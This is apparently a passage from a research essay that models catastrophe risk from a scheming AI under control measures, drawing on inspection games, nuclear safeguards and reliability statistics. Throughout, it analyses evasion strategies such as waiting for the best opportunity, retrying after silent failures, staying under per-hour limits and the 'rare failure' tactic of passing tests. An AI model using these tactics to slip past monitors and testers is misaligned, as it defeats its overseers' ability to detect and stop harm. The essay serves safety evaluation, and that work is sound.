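Recognising good opportunities matters much more. If the AI could not tell good opportunities from ordinary ones, it would gain nothing by waiting, and the total risk would stay at 1.2% for any number of opportunities. But its judgement does not have to be perfect. If it recognised the good opportunities but also mistook 1% of the ordinary ones for good, about half of those it judged good would be ordinary, and the risk for 100 opportunities would still be 22%.

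If we assume the AI gets only one attempt, it cannot attack at every opportunity. It also has a reason to wait for a better opportunity, because attacking at an ordinary one would use up its only chance.

The AI may not know how long its deployment will last, which makes waiting less attractive. If the deployment has a 2% chance of ending without warning after each opportunity, an AI that waits for a good opportunity succeeds about 17% of the time. Unpredictable endings would therefore lower the total risk. In this model, though, waiting is still better for the AI than attacking at once on an ordinary opportunity, unless the chance that no further opportunity comes is above about 40%.

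Nobody has measured how much real opportunities for a scheming AI differ, but researchers have measured a related quantity, the chance that a given query draws a harmful answer from a model. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, without trying to trick the model, can change this chance by several orders of magnitude. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest chance in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set. They used this to forecast the highest chance among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and for misuse 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

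Jones and colleagues calculate two kinds of risk for a set of n queries, where pᵢ is the chance that query i draws the harmful behaviour:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

The aggregate risk suits a model that might fail on any query. If the pᵢ were instead the chances that an attack succeeds on each opportunity, the worst-query risk would be the total risk from an AI that makes one attempt and knows all its opportunities in advance. In both studies, the queries come from outside the model, so neither tests an AI that waits or launches its own attacks. They still make it plausible that the best opportunity is better in a larger deployment, which is the only assumption the small model requires.

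### Averaging the total afterwards

An engineer could reply that any probability can be averaged over time. The 0.75% does equal 8,760 hours at 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and anyone who knows the number of hours can multiply to recover the total. When a system is dangerous only around take-off, aviation engineers similarly average its risk over the whole flight.

This average is calculated correctly, but people want a rate so that they can apply it to a deployment of a different length, and the average doesn't work for that. Suppose the company in the example by Balesni and colleagues considers a one-month trial of the agent. The hourly rate gives a risk of about 0.06%. If the agent can make its one attempt during that month, and every hour is equally suitable, the risk is actually 0.75%, which is 12 times higher. For a two-year deployment, the rate gives 1.5%, but the risk is still 0.75%.

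The size of the errors changes when opportunities differ. The deployment with 1,000 opportunities has an average risk of 0.05% per opportunity, which suggests a 0.5% risk for a trial with ten, but the risk in the table is 5.5%. Scaling up from the trial overstates the risk. The trial averages 0.55% per opportunity, and a constant hazard at that level would make a catastrophe almost certain over 1,000 opportunities, while the actual risk is 50%. Scaling down is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a short trial look much safer than it is.

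Engineers can correct the take-off system's average for a new flight length because they know when in each flight the hazard occurs. A developer can't make the same correction by working out the hazard rate over time under the worst attack policy if all hours are equally suitable for an attack. In that case, 8,760 policies tie for worst, each with all its hazard in a different hour of the year. They have only their total risk in common, which the developer already knew.

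The AI can also change when it attacks in response to the developer's safeguards. Extra protection during take-off makes an aircraft safer because the danger doesn't move to another part of the flight. Suppose the company strengthens its safeguards so that attacks succeed only 0.1% of the time in all but one of the year's 8,760 hours, and the success rate in the remaining hour stays at 0.75%. The average success rate per hour falls to almost 0.1%, but if the AI can identify the weaker hour and attack then, the total risk is still 0.75%.

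Comparisons between deployments fail for a similar reason. Suppose one company runs 100 copies of an agent for a year with a total risk of 0.75%, and another runs a single copy for a month of 730 hours with a total risk of 0.1%. The risk per agent-hour is 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ for the first company and 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the second. The second deployment looks 160 times more dangerous, although it is 7.5 times less likely to end in catastrophe.

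The first company could object that its agents did 1,200 times as much work, and that society should weigh risk against benefit. That is a fair point about value, and dividing the total risk by the hours worked does show how much risk the company accepted per hour of work. But the ratio holds only for a deployment of that size. A tenth of the work would not necessarily have carried a tenth of the risk, since a smaller deployment might have given the AI the same single attempt. The ratio does correctly rank two companies that propose to do the same work with the same number of agent-hours, but only because it divides both totals by the same number.

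## How detection, silent failure and limited inspection set the total risk

Most of the calculations so far allowed the AI a single attempt. Whether it gets another depends on how the first one ends. An attempt succeeds with probability s. With probability d, the developer detects it in time to prevent the harm and ends the deployment. Otherwise the attempt is a silent failure, which does no harm and goes unnoticed, so the deployment continues and the AI can try again.

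### The risk after k attempts

Suppose a single success causes a catastrophe, and s and d are the same for every attempt. The AI makes a second attempt only if the first fails silently, which has probability 1 − s − d, and a third only if the first two both do. The chance of a catastrophe within k attempts is therefore

s + (1 − s − d)s + (1 − s − d)²s + … + (1 − s − d)ᵏ⁻¹s

Each term is the previous one multiplied by the same factor, so the sum simplifies to

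P(catastrophe within k attempts) = s/(s + d) × [1 − (1 − s − d)ᵏ]

As k grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the risk approaches s/(s + d), the probability that a success comes before a detection. Neither formula includes time, so the risk is the same whether the AI makes its k attempts in one morning or over a year.

The table shows three systems in which 0.5% of attempts succeed.

| Chance of detection per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Limit |
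|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 32% | 50% |

A tester who counted only successful attempts would give all three systems the same score. But the limit is 100 times higher with 0.5% detection than with 99%, because nearly every failure in the system with 0.5% detection is silent and the AI can try again. The data-preparation agent of Balesni and colleagues, with its 0.75% chance of success per attack, resembles the system with 99% detection. If the company ended the deployment at the first detected attack, unlimited attempts would raise the risk only from 0.748% to 0.753%.

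In practice, s and d vary between opportunities, but a similar limit holds. Let r be the largest value of s/(s + d) at any opportunity, whatever has happened before. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then at most r times the chance that it ends the deployment, by success or by detection. A deployment can end only once, so the total risk is at most r, however many attempts the AI makes and whenever it makes them. If detection is always at least 99 times as likely as success, the total risk is at most 1%.

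This also changes which opportunities are dangerous. An AI with only one attempt would do better with a 40% chance of success than a 2% chance. But suppose the developer detects the other 60% of attempts at the first opportunity and only 0.5% of attempts at the second. An AI that can keep trying the second has an 80% chance of succeeding before it is caught, since 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. A red team that looks only for the attack most likely to work on a single attempt would miss the more dangerous policy of repeatedly trying the second opportunity.

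The phrase "whatever has happened before" matters because a silent failure may be evidence of a gap in the monitoring. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a monitor catches every attempt of a certain kind, and a 1% chance that it catches none. Of the attempts it misses, 1 in 100 succeeds. On the first attempt, s is 0.01% and d is 99%, so the formula gives a limit of about 0.01%. But a silent failure can happen only if the monitor catches none of these attempts, so after one the AI can keep trying until it succeeds. The true limit is therefore 1%, about 100 times higher. Without any assumption about later attempts, the developer can say only that the total risk is at most 1 − d, with d measured on the first attempt.

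### When the deployment continues after a success or a detection

Some successes leave the AI in a position to attempt more harm, as when it diverts a small payment and nobody notices. Let N be the expected number of successes before the first detection. A success adds one and leaves the AI where it started, a silent failure leaves it where it started, and a detection ends the count. Therefore

N = s(1 + N) + (1 − s − d)N

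which gives N = s/d. With s at 0.5%, the AI expects 0.005 successes if d is 99%, one if d is 0.5%, and ten if d is 0.05%. This assumes that it has enough opportunities to continue until someone detects it.

Diffuse harm may require many successful acts, and the chance of reaching Z successes before the first detection is (s/(s + d))^Z. Suppose 500 small acts of sabotage would ruin a research programme, and each act succeeds 90% of the time (s = 0.9). If reviewers detect 1% of acts (d = 0.01) and end the deployment at the first detection, the AI reaches 500 successes only 0.4% of the time. If they detect 0.1%, it does so 57% of the time. A 1% detection rate would be nearly useless against a single theft but can protect well against slow sabotage, though only if one detection is enough to stop it.

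Developers might not end a deployment every time they detect an attempt. They might mistake the attempt for an ordinary error, or block it and let the AI continue. If only a fraction g of detections ends the deployment, the limit becomes s/(s + gd). In the system with 99% detection, this raises the limit from 0.5% to 4.8% when g is 10%. When g is zero, the limit is 100%, and the risk passes 50% after 139 attempts. Ending the deployment also does little to reduce the risk if the developer restarts the system without fixing its weaknesses. Ten such deployments, each with a limit of 0.5%, together have a risk of about 4.9%.

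Ferguson and Melolidakis's *On the Inspection Game* studies a contest that continues after a detection. A polluter has loads of toxic waste and can dump one a day in a river. It is fined one unit each time the inspector catches it, while legal disposal costs a fixed amount per load. With 20 loads, 20 days, one inspection and legal disposal at half a unit per load, the inspector's best plan is to use the inspection on the first day with probability one half, even though this may leave the river unguarded for the other 19 days. The polluter's expected cost is just under one unit, compared with ten for disposing of everything legally, because a single inspection can lead to at most one fine. If the first detection stopped all further dumping, the inspection could also prevent the remaining loads from being dumped.

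### An AI that has something to lose

An AI might also hold back because detection would cost it future opportunities. Suppose it values a success at G and would lose L if the developer detected it. If it keeps trying until one or the other happens, its expected gain is

(sG − dL)/(s + d)

This is positive only if G/L is greater than d/s. With 99% detection and 0.5% success, the AI has to value success at more than 198 times the loss from detection. If detection falls to 0.5%, G only has to be greater than L. If all opportunities are alike, a silent failure doesn't change the comparison, so the AI attempts harm either at every opportunity or never.

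Such an AI may well attempt less, which lowers the expected risk. The worst-case limit of s/(s + d) stays the same unless the developer can show that the AI has much to lose and takes that loss into account. Developers cannot directly observe G and L, and the policies in a control evaluation normally include an AI that doesn't care about detection.

Heavier penalties can also lead the defender to inspect less. In Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, a person decides whether to break a rule while an inspector decides whether to check. A violation brings a profit l, an inspection costs c and catches a violator with probability λ, and a violator who gets caught pays the inspector a fine f. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour,

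P(violation) = c/(λ(l + f)) and P(inspection) = l/(λ(l + f))

With l = 4, f = 6, c = 1 and λ = 0.8, the person violates 12.5% of the time and the inspector checks half the time. If the fine f rises to 16, both rates halve. With fewer checks, a violator escapes 80% of the time instead of 60%.

Kolokoltsov and colleagues report a different conclusion by Tsebelis, who first applied inspection games to crime. He held that a larger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law, but not the crime rate. The conclusions differ because they rest on different assumptions about who receives the fine. If it goes to someone other than the inspector, the equilibrium chance of a violation is c/(λl), or 31% in the example, whatever the size of the fine. Under either assumption, raising the penalty makes a violation more likely to succeed. Control safety assumes that an attempt occurs, so it would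 count this as a loss of protection.

### A fixed number of inspections

Human reviewers cannot examine everything an AI does, so a developer may have to choose which periods to inspect. Suppose the developer inspects m of n periods, picks them at random and keeps the choice secret. An inspection always detects a violation in its period, and the AI commits one violation. Whichever period the AI picks, the developer inspects it with probability m/n, so

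P(escape) = 1 − m/n

With 20 inspections in 1,000 periods, the AI escapes 98% of the time. If the deployment grows to 2,000 periods with the same 20 inspections, it escapes 99% of the time. Although protection is slightly worse, the expected number of missed violations per period falls by about half, from 0.98 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00098, to 0.99 ÷ 2,000, or 0.000495. To keep the chance of escape at 98%, the developer would need 40 inspections. If each inspection detects only 80% of the violations in its period, the chance of escape with m inspections in n periods becomes 1 − 0.8m/n, or 98.4% in the shorter deployment.

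The calculation assumes that the AI learns nothing from earlier inspections. The operators of a factory under an arms-control treaty, however, can count the inspectors' visits and break the treaty after the last one, when no further inspection can catch them.

### Dresher's inspection game

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed this situation at the RAND Corporation. An inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. In the standard version of the game, the other side, the inspectee, commits at most one violation. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, trace the field back to such disarmament problems in the 1960s.

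In each period, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the inspectee simultaneously decides whether to violate. The inspectee knows how many inspections remain. The inspector detects a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens, and detection ends the game. A violation in a period without an inspection goes unnoticed, so the inspector may keep guarding against a violation that has already happened.

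*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the game to allow several violations. The inspectee intends up to k violations, at most one per period, and gains a reward gᵢ for the i-th success. The rewards can differ. For example, a thief who steals nuclear material in small amounts might gain most from the theft that provides enough for a bomb. If the inspector catches the inspectee, it keeps its earlier rewards but incurs a penalty of b times the reward it was about to collect.

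Let w(n, m, k) be the inspectee's expected gain with n periods, m inspections and k intended violations remaining. The inspector wants to make this as small as possible. The first period leads to one of four results:

| | Inspectee obeys | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | w(n−1, m−1, k) | −b·g₁, and the game ends |
| Inspector does not inspect | w(n−1, m, k) | g₁ + w(n−1, m, k−1) |

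After a success, the next reward replaces g₁. If at least as many inspections as periods remain, the inspector can inspect every period, so the inspectee obeys and w is zero. If no inspections remain, the inspectee collects a reward in every period until it runs out of periods or intended violations. One can solve any larger game by working backwards from these two cases.

In every other case, both sides have to randomise. If inspection were certain, the inspectee would obey, and the inspector would then prefer to save the inspection. If there were certain to be no inspection, the inspectee would violate. The inspector therefore inspects with the probability that makes obeying and violating equally attractive to the inspectee.

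### A game with two periods

In a simple example, an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and an inspectee intends one violation. The inspectee gains 1 by violating in a period without an inspection and loses 1 by violating in a period with one. If the inspector inspects in the first period and the inspectee obeys, no inspection remains, so the inspectee can violate in the second period and gain 1. If neither acts in the first period, the inspector can inspect in the second, and the inspectee gains nothing.

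Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects first. Obeying in the first period gives the inspectee an expected gain of p, and violating gives (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. These are equal when p = 1/3, and the expected gain is then also 1/3. A similar calculation shows that the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 1/3. Over both periods, the inspectee violates undetected with probability 4/9, is caught with probability 1/9, and does not violate with probability 4/9.

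Von Stengel solves the game for any number of periods. Let C(n, m) be the number of ways to choose m periods out of n, which is zero if m is greater than n. Then

w(n, m, k) = [g₁C(n−1, m) + g₂C(n−2, m) + … + gₖC(n−k, m)] / S(n, m)

S(n, m) = C(n, 0)bᵐ + C(n, 1)bᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(n, m)

P(inspection in the first period) = S(n−1, m−1) / S(n, m)

For the two-period game, the numerator is C(1, 1) = 1 and S(2, 1) is 1 + 2 = 3, which gives 1/3 again.

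The probability of inspection depends on neither k nor the rewards, so the inspector can play the best strategy without knowing whether earlier violations have gone unnoticed. In a game with three periods, one inspection and two intended violations, again with rewards and a penalty factor of 1, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still available in the second period, the inspector uses it then with probability 1/3, whether or not the inspectee has already violated. Von Stengel proves that the inspector can disregard unnoticed violations in this way only when penalties are proportional to rewards. With one fixed penalty and unequal rewards, the best probability would depend on past violations that the inspector cannot see.

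### What watching the inspector is worth

When b is zero, detection ends the game but brings no further penalty. This is the natural worst case for an AI that cares only about success. S(n, m) is then C(n, m), and for one violation with a reward of 1 the formula reduces to

w(n, m, 1) = C(n−1, m)/C(n, m) = 1 − m/n

This is the same chance of escape as with secret inspections, so the inspectee gains nothing from counting the visits. If it waits and sees an inspection, later periods become safer for it, but if it sees none, they become more dangerous. The two effects cancel exactly when the inspector is equally likely to choose any set of m periods.

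Several violations give a different relation between the total and the rate. Suppose the inspectee violates as often as it can, with b at zero and a reward of 1 each time. Its expected number of successes is

(n − m)/(m + 1)

With 20 inspections, this is about 47 in 1,000 periods and 94 in 2,000. The three-outcome model gives similar figures. In the shorter deployment, an attempt succeeds 98% of the time and meets an inspection 2% of the time, so s/d is 49. Doubling the number of periods here doubles the total and leaves the rate at about 0.047 per period. When the inspectee planned a single violation under the same inspections, doubling the periods left the total almost unchanged and halved the rate.

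Penalties lower the inspectee's gain but never remove it while there are more periods than inspections, because the inspectee can obey and hope that the inspections run out. In the game with 1,000 periods, 20 inspections and one violation, the expected gain falls from 0.98 to 0.96 with a penalty equal to the reward, and to 0.78 with a penalty ten times the reward.

### Committing to a schedule

In Dresher's game, neither side can commit to a strategy in advance. Maschler extended the game in 1966 by letting the inspector announce the probabilities of inspection and use a roulette wheel or similar device to decide whether to inspect. He also dropped the assumption that one side's loss is always the other's gain, because a detected violation is bad for the inspector too. It means the treaty has failed to deter.

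In von Stengel's version with several violations, the inspector commits to the same probabilities as before, but the inspectee now obeys while any inspections remain and violates only after they run out, so the inspector never catches a violation. While inspections remain, these probabilities leave the inspectee indifferent between obeying and violating, but the inspector can make it prefer to obey by inspecting very slightly more often.

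In the two-period game, suppose a detected violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one. Without commitment, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 2/3 and succeeds overall with probability 5/9, or 56%. With commitment, it succeeds only if the inspector uses the inspection in the first period, which happens with probability 1/3. Commitment halves the inspector's expected loss, from 2/3 to 1/3, while the inspectee's expected gain stays at 1/3.

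The inspector must be unable to back out of its commitment. If it knows that the inspectee will obey, it would rather save the inspection, and an inspectee that expects this will violate. A developer could use a public source of random numbers to choose which days' work to review, so that outsiders could check that it kept to the schedule. But commitment works by changing what the inspectee chooses to do. When b is zero and there is one violation, the chance of success is 1 − m/n with or without commitment.

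### Abrupt and protracted diversion of nuclear material

The inspector in the games above can make only a limited number of visits. Nuclear inspectors also face measurement errors, even when they count all the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons or to unknown purposes. A diversion is abrupt if a plant operator takes the material all at once, and protracted if the operator takes it a little at a time. An abrupt diversion roughly corresponds to a single large theft, and a protracted one to diffuse harm.

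Inspectors look for both by adding a plant's measured inflows to its opening stock, subtracting the outflows and comparing the result with a count of the closing stock. The difference is the "material unaccounted for". Because of measurement errors, it is rarely zero even when nothing has been diverted, so inspectors raise an alarm only if it exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, they detect more diversions but raise more false alarms.

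Twelve monthly material balances can give no better guaranteed chance of detecting a loss than one yearly balance. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) sets out this result from *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981). It assumes that the inspectors fix the probability of a false alarm over the whole year, and that the operator knows how they will test and spreads a fixed total loss M over the months in the way that is hardest to detect. The test with the highest guaranteed chance of detection then uses only the balance for the whole year and ignores the stock counts in between.

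When inspectors add up the monthly balances, each intermediate count cancels out, because the closing stock of one month is the opening stock of the next. The errors in those counts cancel out too. If σ is the standard deviation of the error in the yearly balance, α is the allowed chance of a false alarm, and errors follow a normal distribution, then

P(detection) = Φ(M/σ − z)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. The months do not appear in the formula, so for this test the operator gains nothing by choosing one pattern of theft over another.

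In a hypothetical plant, the measurement errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 kg for each stock count and 0.5 kg for each month's measured flow. The operator takes 8 kg during the year. The inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, which they can split evenly across the 12 monthly tests, allowing each a 1 in 240 chance.

| Pattern of diversion | Monthly tests | One yearly test |
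|---|---|---|
| 8 kg in one month | over 99%, within the month | 97%, at the end of the year |
| 0.67 kg every month | at most 17% over the year | 97%, at the end of the year |

The monthly tests work very well against an abrupt diversion, but an operator who knows about them can take the material so slowly that each month's loss is smaller than the usual measurement error. A developer who limited suspicious actions only by the hour would leave a similar gap, because an AI could stay under the limit every hour while the total grew.

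The theorem assumes that the operator takes a fixed total and that the plant's records are genuine. It also gives no weight to how soon the inspectors detect the loss, which is a serious omission for material that could go into a bomb before the year is over. Avenhaus (1984), in *Decision Procedures for Material Balance Sequences*, expresses the aims of international safeguards as a high probability of detection and a short expected time to detection. Avenhaus and colleagues point out that these aims conflict, since waiting for the full balance makes detection more likely, while testing early shortens the time to detection. When they compared several procedures on a model of a large reprocessing plant, none was best under all circumstances.

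Game theory also leads to the test on the cumulative balance. Avenhaus and Frick (1974), in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, modelled diversion over several stock-taking periods as a game. In Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, the operator decides whether to divert material and how to spread the theft over time, and the inspector decides when to raise an alarm. This test is the inspector's equilibrium strategy when the timing of detection does not matter. Avenhaus and Zamir then made early detection valuable and let the operator abandon a diversion after seeing a suspiciously large balance. The resulting equations were too complex to solve exactly, so they solved them numerically.

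Inspectors who want both kinds of protection can divide the allowance for false alarms between the two tests. Avenhaus and colleagues warn against running many tests at once, because false alarms would become too frequent. In the invented plant, the inspectors could keep the total within 5% by giving 4 percentage points to the yearly test and sharing the remaining point among the monthly ones. They would then detect an abrupt diversion within the month about 99% of the time, and any pattern of diversion by the end of the year at least 96% of the time. They would usually still not detect a slow diversion until the end of the year.

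## What failure-free operation can and cannot show

Engineers estimate failure rates for pumps and valves by counting failures in past use, but equipment that meets a strict target may never have failed. Its record is then just a number of hours or demands without a failure, and the engineer has to work out how low a failure rate that record supports.

### The rule of three

Suppose a valve opens correctly in all of n tests. If the tests are independent and the valve has the same probability p of sticking each time, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer wants to know how large p could be before a clean record would be surprising. With the usual threshold of 5%, the answer comes from

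(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p, its probability of failure per test, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, for example, the bound is about 1%. The 95% means that if p were above 1%, at least 95% of such test series would include a failure. It does not mean that p is below 1% with 95% probability, because that also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the tests. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. A single failure in the n tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

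For equipment that runs continuously at a constant failure rate λ, the chance of T hours without a failure is exp(−λT), so T failure-free hours give a 95% upper confidence bound on λ of about 3/T.

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 4 months |
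| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The fleet of 500 airliners in the earlier example flies 30 million hours over its lifetime. If a particular catastrophic failure never happens in that time, the record supports an upper bound of 10⁻⁷ per hour on its rate, which is 100 times the limit the aircraft had to meet before its first passenger flight.

### Why testing runs out even for ordinary software

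Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same result with Bayesian statistics, which combine the test record with the observer's earlier beliefs. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, t₀ hours without a failure give

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

The chance of surviving another t₀ hours is therefore one half. This observer needs to have seen a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

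In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure if they were running a single copy, and 114 years if they were running 10,000.

Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the wait enough. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures that the program had reached, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule that out is another long run without failure. Butler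 and Finelli fitted a trend to the bugs that earlier researchers had found in six programs and extended it to a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. By that estimate, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach this target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

There are exceptions. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, but a system that needs to act once a day handles few inputs in its life. If testers can run each of those inputs in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. That figure is optimistic because, as Butler and Finelli note, slow systems usually take longer to process each input. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doesn't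 expect this to be practical in every case. He also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, while another notes how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and denied setting any fixed numerical limit, although other writers often credited them with one. What testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence they want. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

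AI developers are in a similar position. A million copies of an agent would complete 3 billion agent-hours in about four months, so a developer could accumulate enough hours to test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per agent-hour. Interpreting a record with no failures would be harder.

### Tests and deployment as different processes

The rule of three holds only if the tests and later use are draws from one process with the same failure probability throughout. Meeting this condition takes some care even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that they know of no way to predict reliability at one from tests at the other. But ordinary software doesn't behave differently because it is being tested, so an engineer who copies the conditions of use closely enough gets a valid sample.

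The probability that a scheming AI causes a failure is the chance that it makes an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A clean record may reflect strong safeguards or an absence of attempts, and the AI controls whether it makes an attempt. It may also behave differently in tests and in use. Balesni and colleagues discuss "honeypots", staged opportunities for harm that a misaligned AI would have reason to take. They suggest that such an AI might still decline because it doesn't believe the opportunity is real, because it considers the opportunity too poor to be worth the risk, or because it follows the "rare failure" strategy of acting on only a small random fraction of good opportunities. Evidence that the AI cannot recognise a honeypot mainly helps rule out the first explanation.

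The rare-failure strategy is the easiest of these to analyse, because the AI behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. As in the earlier example, an AI that acts on 1 opportunity in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without an attempt. If nothing stopped the deployment, the AI would make about 100 attempts in a million opportunities. If each attempt had the 0.75% chance of success from the example by Balesni and colleagues, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 53%.

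The rule of three gives a correct bound here. After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the attempt rate is 0.3%, and the true rate is 0.01%. But the bound is too weak to be useful, since 0.3% of a million opportunities is 3,000 attempts. The testers would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one attempt.

The AI might also use a rate other than 1 in 10,000. For any fixed rate q, the chance that it passes m tests and then makes at least one attempt in n opportunities is

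(1 − q)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

A very low q makes the second factor small, and a high q makes the first one small. The largest value over all q depends almost entirely on the ratio of m to n.

| Tests per deployment opportunity | Worst-case chance of a clean test followed by an attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 72% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

To keep this chance below 1%, the developer needs nearly 40 tests for every opportunity in the deployment. Developers normally test on a far smaller scale than they deploy. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

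More tests help only while the failure rate stays fixed. An AI that never attempts harm during tests will pass any number of them. Butler and Finelli foresaw a mild version of this problem. Their formulas assume a constant failure probability, and they say in a footnote that if it changed over a mission, testers would have to put the system into a random state for each point in time and test it there. If an AI's decision depends on its circumstances, testers would have to reproduce every kind of circumstance that might affect that decision, including those that exist only in real use.

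A clean record is also evidence of a low failure rate only if someone would have noticed a failure. A stopped pump is hard to miss, but an attempt can fail without anyone noticing. If testers notice only a fraction d of attempts, n clean tests bound the attempt rate at 3/(dn) instead of 3/n. When they notice 30% of attempts, 1,000 clean tests give a bound of 1% instead of 0.3%. Testers need an estimate of d, which they can't get from a record with no attempts in it.

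The problem is less severe for diffuse harm, because an AI that needs hundreds of bad actions cannot keep them so rare, and random checks will probably find some. For concentrated harm, red teams can carry out attacks themselves and measure conditional effectiveness, the probability that protection defeats an attack if one is made.

### Extrapolating from small tests to large deployments

Some researchers try to learn more from a small test by measuring how close a model came to failing. A query that got a harmless answer once might still get a harmful one in 1 of 10,000 repetitions. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability.

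The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line once ψ is high enough. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it. The forecast for n queries is the score that a share of 1/n of all queries would exceed.

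On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the line puts p at 0.1% for the worst of 100 queries and 1% for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases take it to 3.1 and 2.0, so the developer can forecast a p of about 5% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000 before anyone has written those queries.

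To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the true highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. Across these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some of the others missed by far more. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

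In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied a model's standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the test set had raised the chance above 50%, which is when a forecast matters most. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in more open-ended situations.

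Elicitation probabilities are expensive to measure when they are low. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a substitute, because a computer can calculate it without repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of any harmful answer, with a technique called importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and sample from that. Each harmful answer x then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

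estimated risk = average of [P(x | original model) / P(x | unsafe version)] × harm(x)

Here harm(x) is 1 if an automated judge classifies the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 harmless answers from the original model would only have shown that the probability was below 0.6%.

Angell and colleagues also show how much testing only one answer per query can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only its most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

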